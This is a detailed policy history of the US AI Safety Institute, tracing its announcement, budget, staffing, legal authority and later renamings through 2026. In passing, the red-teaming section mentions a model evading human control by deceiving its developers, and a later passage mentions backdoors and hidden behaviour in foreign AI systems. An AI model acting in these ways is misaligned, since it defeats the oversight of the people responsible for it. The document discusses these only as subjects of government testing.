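One of the two sets of opening remarks that NIST published, *U.S. AI Safety Institute (USAISI) Workshop on Collaboration*, is probably by Locascio, since the speaker talks about NIST's history and methods as their own. The speaker called the AI Risk Management Framework "our touchstone" and did not single out frontier models or discrimination. The speaker also said that no research group or company had a secret answer, and that "the solution cannot be secret" because open knowledge of safety created trust.

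Open publication suits a broad mission better than one focused on frontier models. NIST could publish a full method for measuring bias so that others could check it, but it would be dangerous to publish a detailed account of how testers got a model to explain a step in making a nerve agent. The consortium notice likewise promised that its work would be "open and transparent", but the workshop slides later added the qualification "where possible".

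Those slides are the most detailed account of the institute's plans from that month. Tabassi and Taylor (2023), in *A USAISI Workshop*, divided the institute into three "pillars": research, implementation and the consortium. Research included the science of AI safety and guidance on authenticating content. Implementation included testbeds, red-teaming and risk management "profiles" for particular uses of AI. Two of their colleagues then proposed four working groups for the consortium:

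- generative AI, covering its risks and capabilities;
- synthetic content, including deepfakes;
- evaluating AI capabilities, including red-teaming and testing before and after release;
- society and technology.

The colleagues were Kamie Roberts, who managed NIST's work on the order, and Reva Schwartz, who led its research on AI bias. Schwartz's part in the presentation suggests that NIST saw bias as part of the institute's work. Another slide listed the aim of assessing the effects of "current and next generation AI on individuals and society", which is close to Harris's language. But the two topics listed for the society and technology group were standards and putting the risk framework into practice, neither of which deals specifically with the harms she described.

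On balance, the workshop suggests that the institute had one broad mission. One or two of the four groups covered frontier testing, depending on how generative AI is counted, and nobody presented such testing as the purpose of the whole institute. But NIST was trying to recruit as many kinds of organisation as possible, so it had good reason to make the work sound broad. The consortium was also only one of the three pillars, and a public meeting was not a suitable place to plan tests of unreleased models.

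Officials had most likely agreed on what the institute could work on but had not decided what it would do first. They could put off that decision because the institute had no director to make it and no money to divide. Harris and Raimondo emphasized different things that day, but there was no public sign that their offices had argued about it.

### Reactions from civil society

People who worried most about present harms were pleased with Harris, and some of them assumed that the institute would use her definition. In *Following Speech on AI at US Embassy in London* (2023), a statement from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, Jacobs and Markey praised Harris for "adopting an inclusive definition of AI safety" the day after they had asked for one, and repeated Harris's call for legislation.

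On 10 November the Tech Oversight Project (2023) published a letter to Harris from 19 advocacy groups, including two teachers' unions, Public Citizen and Access Now. The groups thanked her for shifting attention to discriminatory algorithms, deepfakes and facial recognition. They welcomed the institute as a step "toward a people-first regulatory environment" and said it would guide the government's efforts to protect people from AI. This description was optimistic, since the institute would have no power to regulate, and it bore little resemblance to Raimondo's remarks.

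Amba Kak, who ran the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, went further in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (Kak, 2023). She quoted Harris's health-care and facial recognition examples with approval and asked "safety for whom?" She argued that AI safety was more than "a purely scientific endeavor to be studied in lab settings", and that testers had to examine systems where people actually used them. This challenged the whole plan for a testing institute as well as its list of subjects. She also doubted that voluntary tests would last unless lawmakers put them into national rules, and asked whether the evaluators would have the money, access and legal protection to be independent.

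Kak was one of the few people from civil society in the room on the summit's second day. Most of the groups that had come to London met separately at the British Library because they were not on the guest list, Michael Frank wrote in CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*. Some of them believed that powerful companies had taken over the idea of AI safety, and that talk of distant dangers was distracting governments from problems the companies were already causing. Frank thought Harris had given a more diplomatic version of this complaint.

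British officials thought this unfair. Matt Clifford, who led Sunak's preparations for the summit, told reporters that the distinction between short-term and long-term risks was "overblown", because companies were already training models that were in some cases 50 times more powerful than existing ones. Clifford's reply answered the charge that the dangers were remote, but not Harris's point that people were suffering harm now. Ian Hogarth gave a better reply, saying that the British taskforce had presented evidence at the summit on both societal harms and catastrophic risks, and adding, "We care about both".

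Harris's intervention drew some criticism in London. MacAskill and Coulter reported in Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum" of AI risks* (2023) that she had invited research groups to a closed-door event at the embassy that day, so some guests might have to leave Bletchley Park early. Sachin Dev Duggal, the founder of a London AI company, said that this "undermines the core focus here".

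### Reactions from people focused on extreme risks

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that had organised a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI that May, was positive about the institute. Its newsletter of 15 November, *National Institutions for AI Safety*, treated the British, American and Singaporean bodies as answers to the Collingridge dilemma, in which a government needs time to understand a new technology, but by the time it does, the technology may be too widespread to control. Testing models early would give governments information sooner.

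The newsletter explained what the American institute would do by quoting the Commerce Department's three promises rather than Harris's definition. The Commerce version was reassuring to people with this group's priorities because it committed the government to evaluating the most advanced models. Their main worry was that Congress had appropriated no money for the institute, as the newsletter pointed out.

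The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about the danger of AI wiping out humanity, was disappointed by the softer language that officials used at the summit. In *On the UK Summit* he noted that Sunak, who had previously spoken clearly about existential risk, conspicuously avoided it in his closing speech. But he didn't think attention to present harms was the problem. He enthusiastically agreed with a summit guest that many solutions, such as making infrastructure harder to attack, help with both kinds of risk. He called the argument that one distracts from the other "itself a distraction".

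This is the best argument from that side for a broad institute. It applies well to some safeguards, but less well to the time of a small staff, which NIST would have to divide.

Others were ruder. Colwell, in *Kamala Harris doesn’t get AI*, a column for the Spectator, a British magazine, dismissed the speech as "14 minutes of waffle" on what he called the most important issue facing humanity. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wants faster adoption of AI, made the opposite complaint. In Castro, in *Jumping on the Bletchley Declaration’s Existential AI Risk Bandwagon Hurts the US*, he objected that Harris had warned of threats to humanity's existence "bluntly" and without caveats, while even Sunak had admitted that some experts thought they would never happen. (He also wrote that she said this at the summit, which she didn't.)

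Castro nevertheless liked the institute. He wanted the United States to seek international recognition for it and have it produce common definitions of terms such as "frontier models", guidelines for red-teaming, and testing methods. He described a narrower purpose than Harris did and sounded less alarmed than Raimondo. His description was probably the closest to NIST's traditional work.

The institute later moved towards Raimondo's emphasis, and by July 2024 Elizabeth Kelly was leaving AI in lending and hiring to existing regulators. In June 2025 the Trump administration removed "safety" from the institute's name.

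## From announcement to working body

When US officials announced the institute on 1 November 2023, their statements differed on whether it already existed. Harris told her London audience that she and Biden "have established" it. The White House wrote in its fact sheet for the trip that the administration "is establishing" it. The Department of Commerce, which was responsible for setting it up, wrote that it "will establish" the institute. Commerce's wording was the most accurate, because officials had not yet announced a director, staff or budget.

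Three months later, official wording was still inconsistent about whether the institute already existed. When NIST announced the institute's leaders in February 2024, it wrote in the first sentence that the institute "will be established" and in the third that it "was established". In March, about a month after the director was named, the White House wrote in Biden's fiscal 2025 budget proposal that NIST "would establish" the institute with the requested money.

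Some of this is probably press officers reusing old text. But there was also no obvious date, since no law or presidential order had created the institute. Six leaders of the House Science Committee and its subcommittees attributed the institute to the executive order. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023) describes it as "established in" the order, which never mentions it. In its account of the 2025 budget, NIST correctly wrote that Biden first gave the agency its duties, and that Harris and Raimondo announced the institute "shortly thereafter in November".

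A more useful way to date the institute is to ask when it acquired each of the things that a working body needs.

| What a working body needs | When the institute got it | Days after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| A name, a host and a purpose | 1 November 2023 | 0 |
| A director | 7 February 2024 | 98 |
| Partners at home | 8 February 2024 | 99 |
| Staff of its own | Mostly after about 20 February 2024 | 111 or more |
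| Money that Congress had approved for it | 9 March 2024 | 129 |
| A signed agreement with a foreign partner | 1 April 2024 | 152 |
| A published strategy | 21 May 2024 | 202 |
| Published guidance | 26 July 2024 | 268 |
| A founding law or presidential order | None by July 2024 | – |

7 February 2024 is probably the best single date for when the institute became a working body, because from then on companies and members of Congress knew who was in charge. Late July is the better choice if only finished work counts. The staff date is an estimate. The law of March 2024 let NIST spend money on the institute but didn't describe what it was, so the law is a weak substitute for a founding document.

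### The call for members

NIST began by recruiting partners, which it could do without a budget. On 2 November, the day after the announcement, it invited organisations to join the institute's consortium and gave them until 2 December to send a letter of interest. Members would sign a cooperative research and development agreement, under which a federal laboratory and its partners pool staff, equipment and know-how, but the laboratory does not pay the partners.

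NIST expected members to bring expertise in subjects such as AI measurement or economic analysis. It also asked them for models, data and products, infrastructure to support joint projects, and space to host visiting researchers and conferences.

The drawback was that some of those outsiders would be the companies whose models the institute wanted to evaluate. Raimondo openly acknowledged this dependence. According to Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute*, she said at Bletchley, "We can't do it alone, the private sector must step up", and told academics and executives in the audience to expect a call.

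At the workshop on 17 November, officials were already talking about the consortium as though it existed. One speaker's opening remarks mentioned "our consortium's work" two weeks before the deadline for expressing interest in joining (NIST, 2023). The same speaker described the institute as a new resource "that we will seek to leverage", although the institute was holding the meeting.

Raimondo announced the consortium's creation on 8 February 2024. According to the Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety*, it had more than 200 members, including companies, universities, non-profit groups and state and local governments. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta joined, but Elon Musk's companies xAI and Tesla did not.

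The department called the consortium the "largest collection of test and evaluation teams established to date". This was generous, because the teams still worked for their own employers, so the institute gained many people to consult but no testers of its own. NIST let members contribute any combination of expertise, products, data and models, so a company could join by lending a few specialists and never show the government an unreleased model.

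### Questions from the House Science Committee

NIST also planned to get outside help through grants, which quickly worried members of the House Science Committee. Heather Vaughan, a spokesperson for the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, described the plan in a Politico report reposted as *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. She said NIST staff told committee staff on 2 November that the agency intended to give AI safety research grants to two outside groups, with no apparent competition or public notice. Committee members became more worried when NIST did not mention the plan at the 17 November workshop or in its 11 December briefing to congressional staff.

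If Vaughan's account is right, NIST told Congress about two hand-picked grant recipients on the same day it publicly invited everyone to join the consortium.

On 14 December, 43 days after the announcement, Lucas and the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, sent a letter to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. Four subcommittee leaders, two from each party, also signed it. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) presented the letter mainly as a request for details about how the institute would fund and oversee research. The signatories wanted a briefing on the process and wanted NIST to award any money transparently.

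They also criticized the field that NIST was about to fund. They wrote, as quoted by the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and lacked the quality that comes from revising work after expert criticism. Researchers in the field disagreed about its scope and definitions. The members didn't want NIST to rush, and thought that developing new sets of tests for successive generations of language models "could itself take years", even before anyone considered how people used the models in practice.

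The complaint about procedure was the stronger of the two. A public agency that gives grants without competition should have a good reason, and NIST offered none in public. The complaint about quality was also reasonable, but harder to resolve. Peer-reviewed work on testing models for dangerous capabilities was scarce in 2023 because the field was new, and Biden had given NIST until the following July to write guidance on such testing. NIST could not have waited for a mature literature and still met its deadlines.

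The letter didn't name the two groups. Two people told Politico, on condition of anonymity, that one of them was the RAND Corporation, whose staff had helped the White House with the executive order. One of these sources was a policy professional at a large technology company, which would have had its own views on who should advise the government about AI. The letter itself gives the claim some support, because its footnotes listed a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of research without academic peer review. Vaughan would neither confirm nor deny that RAND was one of the groups, and RAND did not respond.

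A NIST spokesperson replied that the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process" to support cooperative research and that "no determinations have been made". The spokesperson would not say whether NIST staff had told the committee on 2 November that they planned to work with RAND. The reply largely gave the lawmakers what they had asked for without admitting that there had been a different plan. It doesn't contradict Vaughan, since staff could have intended in November to make two grants that no one had formally approved by December.

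Ten weeks later, three of the six signatories, Lofgren, Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte, asked their colleagues to give the institute $10 million.

### The first leaders and staff

Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer on 7 February. Kelly, a lawyer who worked on financial regulation and technology policy at the White House, would manage the institute and coordinate its work with the rest of the government. Tabassi was a NIST scientist who had led the development of the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST put her in charge of the technical programmes, including evaluations of large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

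This division made sense for an institute that depended on other people's cooperation, because Kelly knew the officials who had written Biden's order and Tabassi knew NIST, the agency that had to carry it out. Kelly probably hadn't started work when Raimondo named her, since the announcement described her White House job in the present tense. She said her first priority would be the tasks the order had given NIST, and the main deadline for them was 170 days away.

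It's harder to say when the institute acquired staff. In February 2025, Fortune reported that most of its employees were still on probation, which at American agencies typically lasts a year from the start date, so most must have arrived after about 20 February 2024. This is a rough guide because it leaves out anyone who joined early and had already left, as well as NIST scientists who helped without moving to the institute.

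The agency had few people to spare. In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024), the starting point for its AI research, testing and standards work is 28 positions and $35 million, and these covered more than the institute. NIST asked for 44 more positions:

- 14 computer scientists;
- 12 IT specialists;
- 10 social scientists;
- 4 programme managers;
- 4 administrative and technical support staff.

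The ten social scientists are a small piece of evidence that NIST's plans also had room for Harris's broader idea of AI safety. An agency that wanted only to test frontier models for weapons knowledge would have had little use for them.

Even with approval, NIST assumed that it would fill the jobs gradually, with the equivalent of 33 people working full time in the first year. The most senior computer scientists would earn about $164,000, far less than a leading AI company would pay someone with the right experience. By May 2024 the institute had set up in the San Francisco area, partly to recruit there, although companies that could outbid it were there too.

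### Money

When Harris announced the institute, the government's 2024 fiscal year was a month old and Congress had not passed a full-year budget. Agencies were operating on temporary funding at roughly the previous year's level. That funding included no money for the institute, which had not existed when Congress set the level, so any early spending had to come from NIST's existing money.

In January 2024 two Republican and two Democratic senators asked for $10 million to set up the institute. They argued mostly on grounds of competition, saying the United States would need more NIST research to lead in setting AI safety standards, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024). Their letter, posted on the website of the Office of Sen. Todd Young, went to the leaders of the subcommittee that handles the Commerce Department's budget. On 22 February a bipartisan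 group of House members made the same request for an "additional" $10 million, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024), from the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens.

The institute's supporters wanted $10 million, and the 2024 spending bill included "up to $10 million" to establish it, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer announced in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. He called this a down payment. The Senate passed the bill as part of a $460 billion package, and Biden signed it on 9 March, Ripon Advance reported.

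Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the institute but did not require it to spend the full amount. The same law cut NIST's total budget from $1,627.3 million in fiscal 2023 to $1,460 million in fiscal 2024, according to figures published by NIST. That was a reduction of $167.3 million, or just over 10 per cent.

Locascio said the cut had also led to a hiring freeze and that NIST had let go of students and postdoctoral researchers working on electric vehicle, clinical and biological standards, according to Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024). She said NIST was still on track to meet all its deadlines under the AI order, but that it would be "very, very tough moving forward" without more money for the institute. Agency directors often give such warnings during budget season. But NIST was recruiting AI specialists in California while losing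 scientists elsewhere, which probably caused some resentment of the new institute within the agency.

NIST requested much more for fiscal 2025, an extra $47.7 million for AI that would have brought the total to $82.7 million. The request covered both the institute and NIST's other AI work, without dividing the money between them. The White House put the whole Commerce Department's share of AI money at $65 million, which included carrying out other parts of the order.

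Only about $5.7 million of the increase was for the pay and benefits of new staff. Well over half was for grants ($14 million) and research and development contracts (about $13.5 million). NIST thus still planned to buy a lot of its AI research from outsiders, three months after the House members had questioned how it would choose them.

The agency also had to tell Congress what the money would achieve, and it chose a single measure, the number of benchmarks it would evaluate using new AI testbeds. It projected 3 in 2025, rising to 12 in 2029, with the increase, and zero in every year without it. The zeros are hard to take literally, because NIST already had $35 million a year for AI and an agency asking for money has good reason to make the alternative look bleak. Three benchmarks a year is also a modest target when companies release new models every few months.

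Congress did not provide the increase. In January 2025, the House and Senate had still not agreed on the 2025 budget, according to *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), a memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wanted NIST to get its full request. Congress later extended the 2024 cut through fiscal 2025. A coalition letter published by Public Knowledge (2025) in May noted that NIST could still use no more than $10 million a year for the institute. By comparison, the British institute's predecessor started with £100 million.

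### Leaks and blackouts

The Washington Post published an investigation into the state of NIST's buildings the same week that Schumer announced the $10 million. A VentureBeat article, reposted in Kowatek's *As NIST funding challenges persist, Schumer announces $10 million*, listed a leaking roof, black mould, frequent blackouts and unreliable internet among the findings.

The agency's accounts help explain why this had been building up for years. The NIST submission lists $462.3 million for construction, but $332.3 million of that was for one-time outside projects that Congress had added, leaving only about $130 million for NIST's own buildings. For 2025 the agency proposed dropping the outside projects and spending $178.3 million on modernising a single building.

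The damage mattered most to laboratories with delicate instruments. People who test language models can often work from anywhere with a good connection, so the unreliable internet probably bothered them more than the mould. The institute's more serious problem was its reputation. It had to convince companies that it would keep unreleased models secure and persuade well-paid engineers to work for the government. Stories about blackouts at its parent agency did not help with either.

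### A British partner and a strategy

Raimondo had promised at Bletchley that the institute would form a partnership with its British counterpart. On 1 April 2024 she and Michelle Donelan signed a memorandum of understanding in Washington. Such a memorandum sets out how two governments intend to work together and isn't normally legally binding. Raimondo said the two institutes would understand AI systems better, run more robust evaluations and stay aligned as they developed tests and guidelines.

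The signing was the first big promise from the November announcement that the institute's founders had clearly kept. It also made the institute look more established than it was. Cabinet-level politicians signed for both countries, but the American institute was much less developed than the British one and had received permission to spend its first money only 23 days before. Britain still gained a counterpart to share its methods with in the country where most of the leading AI companies were based.

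Raimondo also said the institutes would address risks "across the full spectrum", to national security and to broader society. This was closer to Harris's speech in London than to Raimondo's own remarks at Bletchley.

The institute's strategy came out on 21 May, as another AI summit opened in Seoul. Kelly's team had taken a little over three months to produce it. NIST summarized the strategy as based on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The institute would advance the science, spread good practice, and support other institutions and help them coordinate. Its plans included testing advanced models, writing guidelines on evaluation and risk reduction, and doing technical research.

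None of this was very surprising after the announcements of the previous November. The problems the institute said it had to solve were more interesting. They included a lack of standard measures for frontier AI and underdeveloped methods for testing it. Anthropic had pointed to the same gaps in April 2023.

Raimondo used the occasion to announce an international network of similar bodies. It would build on the institute's existing links with its counterparts in Britain, Japan, Canada and Singapore and with the European Union's AI Office, and the members would meet in the San Francisco area later that year. As in November, she timed her announcement to a foreign summit, but the institute now had a director and a strategy.

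### One duty from start to finish

The executive order gave NIST 270 days to write red-teaming guidelines for developers. The order assigned this work to NIST itself, so NIST would have had to do it even without the institute.

For the first three months, NIST mostly brought people together and collected opinions, through its November workshop and December request for information. When Raimondo announced the consortium in February, red-teaming guidelines were first on the list of things it would help develop.

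On 29 April 2024 NIST announced a related project, the NIST GenAI challenge, and on 28 May it launched another, ARIA, a programme for testing how AI systems affect people and society in actual use. Both gave NIST more practice in testing AI, but neither was the guidance that the order required.

On 26 July, NIST released *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* and the Dioptra testing software. This was the last day of the 270-day deadline, and 268 days after Harris and Raimondo had announced the institute. The document was the institute's first guidance, although NIST's page about the duty doesn't mention the institute. The page credits the Generative AI Public Working Group, which began work before the consortium existed. When the guidance came out, the institute had had a director for 170 days and approved funding for 139.

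Biden had asked for guidelines on how to red-team a model. The draft covered the broader subject of how developers should manage the risk that people will misuse their models, which includes deciding what to do about any problems they find.

In another respect the subject was narrower. NIST's summary of the draft kept the order's examples of weapons and cyberattacks almost unchanged, but its third example, a model that evades human control through deception or obfuscation, became "helping bad actors to carry out malicious activity in a deceptive and obfuscated manner". The wording is similar, but in NIST's version a person does the deceiving with the model's help, rather than the model itself.

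NIST gave no reason for the change on that page. It may have been made because misuse is easier to write guidance about. Testers can check whether a model gives useful answers to someone planning a poisoning, but in 2024 there was much less agreement on how to test whether a model would deceive its developers. Whoever wrote the web page may also have been summarising a long document in a hurry.

NIST released the document as an "initial public draft", so outsiders could criticise it before the agency settled on a final version. The House members had found this sort of expert scrutiny missing from AI safety research. Because this was only a draft, the order's deadline passed with no finished red-teaming guidelines, even though the White House treated the day's releases as on time. On the page announcing the draft, NIST wrote that it "is developing guidelines for AI evaluation and red-teaming".

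## Legal authority and the revocation of the order

By July 2024 the institute had a director, funding and a first draft of guidance, but Congress had not passed a law establishing it. The Commerce Department had set it up as an office inside NIST, which Congress had already directed to work on AI. This was lawful and let the institute start quickly, but its future depended on the department's next leaders.

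### NIST's existing powers

Congress set out NIST's main AI duties in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of that year's defence bill. These provisions are in section 278h-1 of title 15 of the U.S. Code. The section requires NIST to do some things ("shall") and lets its director choose whether to do others ("may").

| Work | Subsection | Duty or permission |
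|---|---|---|
| Supporting technical standards and guidelines for trustworthy AI | (a)(3) | Duty |
| Supporting standards for testing AI for bias | (a)(4) | Duty |
| Supporting research on safety, benchmarks and auditing methods | (b)(1) | Permission |
| Making contracts, grants and cooperative research agreements, like those with the consortium's members | (b)(5) | Permission |
| Setting up testbeds, including ones that examine how AI systems fail or come under attack | (g) | Permission |

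These provisions cover nearly everything that Raimondo and Harris announced in November 2023. The main gap is the testing of companies' unreleased models, which the section does not specifically mention. For such testing, NIST could probably rely on its permission to support research on measurement, or on a catch-all that lets the director add other areas "critical to the development and deployment" of trustworthy AI. But it could test only what companies chose to share, because the section does not let NIST demand access.

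The statute gave firmer support to Harris's concern with biased algorithms than to Raimondo's concern with frontier models. Congress had required NIST to help develop tests for bias but left research on safety testing largely to the director's discretion.

The section does not create a safety institute. "The Institute" means NIST itself. Subsection (b)(3) lets the director support "one or more institutes", but these belong to a separate national programme of AI research institutes.

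The Commerce Department could set up the institute without Congress first passing a law that named it. A department can generally organize its staff into offices as it likes, as long as the work falls within its statutes and Congress has funded it. Biden's order gave NIST instructions and deadlines for using its existing powers but did not provide funding.

### Speed against permanence

If the administration had waited for Congress to pass a law, it could not have announced the institute at the summit. Sunak announced the summit in June 2023, less than five months before it began, and the House of Representatives had no speaker for most of October and could not pass legislation.

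Even fairly quick legislation would have taken longer. Sponsors introduced the 2020 act in the House in March of that year, and it became law more than nine months later as part of the annual defence bill. At the same pace, a bill introduced in June 2023 would have become law in the spring of 2024. That is not long after Congress first let NIST spend money on the institute, so by this comparison the drawback of waiting looks modest. But a 2023 bill would probably have moved more slowly, because the 2020 act was mostly about research and standards, and AI was a much more contentious subject by 2023.

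A founding act would mainly have protected the institute from a later president, who can revoke an order in a day but cannot repeal a statute without Congress. For example, Trump vetoed the defence bill that contained the 2020 act, for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode him. NIST's AI duties have been law ever since, including during his second term.

An act of Congress could also have set the institute's mission in law. Officials' descriptions of the mission in November 2023 left its priorities open, and Congress could have decided whether frontier models came first. The institute's founders might not have liked the result, since they would have had to negotiate the text with members who disliked parts of their plan.

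Funding is a limited argument for a statute, because an act can authorise spending but Congress still has to appropriate the money in a separate law. The authorisation only sets a ceiling or target. In the 2020 act, Congress authorised $85.2 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal 2024, but NIST had about $35 million a year to spend on AI.

A founding act would have made the institute hard to close, but it would have done much less to ensure that it was run well. An unsympathetic Commerce Secretary could still have appointed a weak director, left posts empty and asked for a tiny budget without breaking the law.

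### The 2024 bills

Members of both parties tried to write the institute into law in 2024. In April, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the *Future of AI Innovation Act* (U.S. Senate, 2024) with two colleagues. The bill relied on NIST's existing law and defined the AI Risk Management Framework by reference to the section that the 2020 act had added. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in July.

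In September the House Science Committee approved its own version, which would have established a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. The name omitted the word "safety" nine months before the Trump administration removed it from the institute's name. A bipartisan group in the House had apparently decided that a blander name would make the bill easier to pass or to defend afterwards.

Neither bill got a vote in its full chamber, and both lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025. It isn't clear exactly why they never got a vote, because the congressional leaders who set the voting schedule did not publicly explain the decision. Both bills had sponsors from both parties, so party loyalty alone doesn't explain it.

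The bill most likely failed because of its timing. The House committee finished it eight weeks before a presidential election. Supporters then needed to get it into the year-end defence bill, as had been done with the 2020 act, but they did not succeed. After Trump won, Republicans had little reason to make a Biden creation permanent weeks before they took over the White House and the Senate. Trump had promised to revoke the order, and Ted Cruz, who was about to become chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, had been attacking NIST's AI safety standards since September. This explanation is an inference from the dates.

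### Why the revocation did not abolish the institute

After Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, agencies no longer had to meet its remaining deadlines, and the Commerce Department was no longer under instruction to collect reports from AI companies. The White House AI Council lost its legal basis because it existed only under section 12 of the order.

Revoking the order did not close the institute, because the order had not created it. NIST still had its powers under the 2020 act, and Congress had let it spend up to $10 million on the institute. The day after the revocation, NIST created a web page titled *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*. The current version of the page lists the statutes first and marks Biden's order "Rescinded".

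On 23 January Trump signed a new order, Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence. It called for a review of actions taken under Biden's order that were, or might be, inconsistent with the new policy. Whether the institute counted as an action under Biden's order is debatable. The order's text suggests it didn't, but Biden's officials had spent more than a year presenting the institute as part of carrying out the order. The answer had limited practical importance, because Trump's officials could keep the institute if they thought it fitted their policy and could close it without a review if they didn't.

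Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, kept the AI Safety Institute but renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and changed much of its mission, without a vote in Congress. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), he wanted the centre to focus more on the potential of commercial AI while it continued to test systems and write guidance. The Department of Commerce also assigned it to look for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in AI systems from adversary countries, and to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

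He could also have closed the institute. Congress requires NIST to support AI standards and tests for bias, but NIST could have done that work without a separate office. The $10 million would not have prevented the closure, because Congress had allowed the spending without requiring it.

The institute survived because the new administration wanted to keep some version of it. A president who opposed government testing altogether could have ended it quickly, but the White House had objected more to how Biden's officials used NIST than to testing AI models. Michael Kratsios had accused those officials of hijacking the agency, yet by January 2026 he was telling House members that CAISI would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

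The second renaming shows the same weakness. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed his "Super Intelligence" order, number 14434 according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Within two weeks CAISI had become CAISSI, very probably because of the order. If Congress had written the old name into a statute, officials could not have replaced it without Congress.

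Officials have changed who runs the centre just as easily. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. In November 2026 the head of NIST was acting director. Two anonymous former officials said the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. In October CNA carried a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre.

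Critics told the Associated Press that this could let politics influence the centre's findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more prominence and money. Both could be right, though a founding act that put the centre in NIST and required it to publish its results would have made political influence less likely.

### The centre's legal standing at the end of 2026

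CAISSI still has no founding act. It remains part of NIST, which used the name "NIST CAISSI" on 24 November 2026 when it requested public comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra help an AI system gives someone with a task (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). The centre also still depends on the 2020 act, under which Congress authorised funding only through fiscal 2025, which ended on 30 September 2025. This doesn't make the work illegal, since Congress often funds programmes whose authorisation has expired. The centre gets $10 million a year.

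Trump has given CAISI some presidential backing, but he could withdraw it if he changed his mind. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the government be at the forefront of evaluating national security risks in frontier models, and named NIST in many of its proposals. In June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI security. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that assessments under this order may build on CAISI's existing evaluations, which depend on voluntary agreements with developers.

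The order, however, gives the main testing job to other agencies. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency must develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and decide which models it covers. Participation is voluntary, and developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order also bars the use of this framework to require licences for new models, as reported in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

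Several bills in 2026 would have given the centre a firmer basis:

- Young and Cantwell reintroduced their bill on 26 February, now written around CAISI. It would authorise the centre to promote voluntary standards and create testbeds with the national laboratories, according to Senator Todd Young's office's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026).
- The U.S. House's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a Democratic bill by Ted Lieu, opens with a section on the centre.
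- Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft Great American AI Act in June. FedScoop reported that it would put the centre into law and authorise $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029.
- Obernolte also sponsored a narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would add the centre to the 2020 act itself.

The narrower bill made the clearest progress. The House Science Committee advanced it on 25 June, a week after its introduction, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP) bill tracker page *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). But the committee left the funding amount open. Obernolte said it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required" (Roll Call, 2026). He also proposed removing a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, then withdrew the proposal because nobody knew the right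 number.

The Great American AI Act would have given the centre ten times as much money, but Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported that it would also override state AI laws for three years, a more divisive proposal. Members of Congress who wanted a permanent centre would therefore have had to accept a limit on what their own states could do. The draft also let the Commerce Secretary appoint the director, so the centre's leadership would still have depended on the administration in power.

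None of these bills had become law by the beginning of December 2026. The year-end defence bill was again the obvious way to pass them, but the lawmakers pushing to add AI provisions to it were mainly concerned with chip exports to China, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also cited a Politico report that Trahan was reworking a different frontier AI bill, which she had written with Obernolte, and might advance it without him. Her new version would override only state laws that were less strict.

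The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would go further than any of the bills on the centre by requiring developers to submit powerful models for review before release. The Commerce Department would write the rules, but the NSA would do the testing, so Congress could make testing compulsory without making the centre permanent.

Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, as the 2024 bills did, and will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump will still have his veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new majorities will press for laws on frontier model safety, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government.
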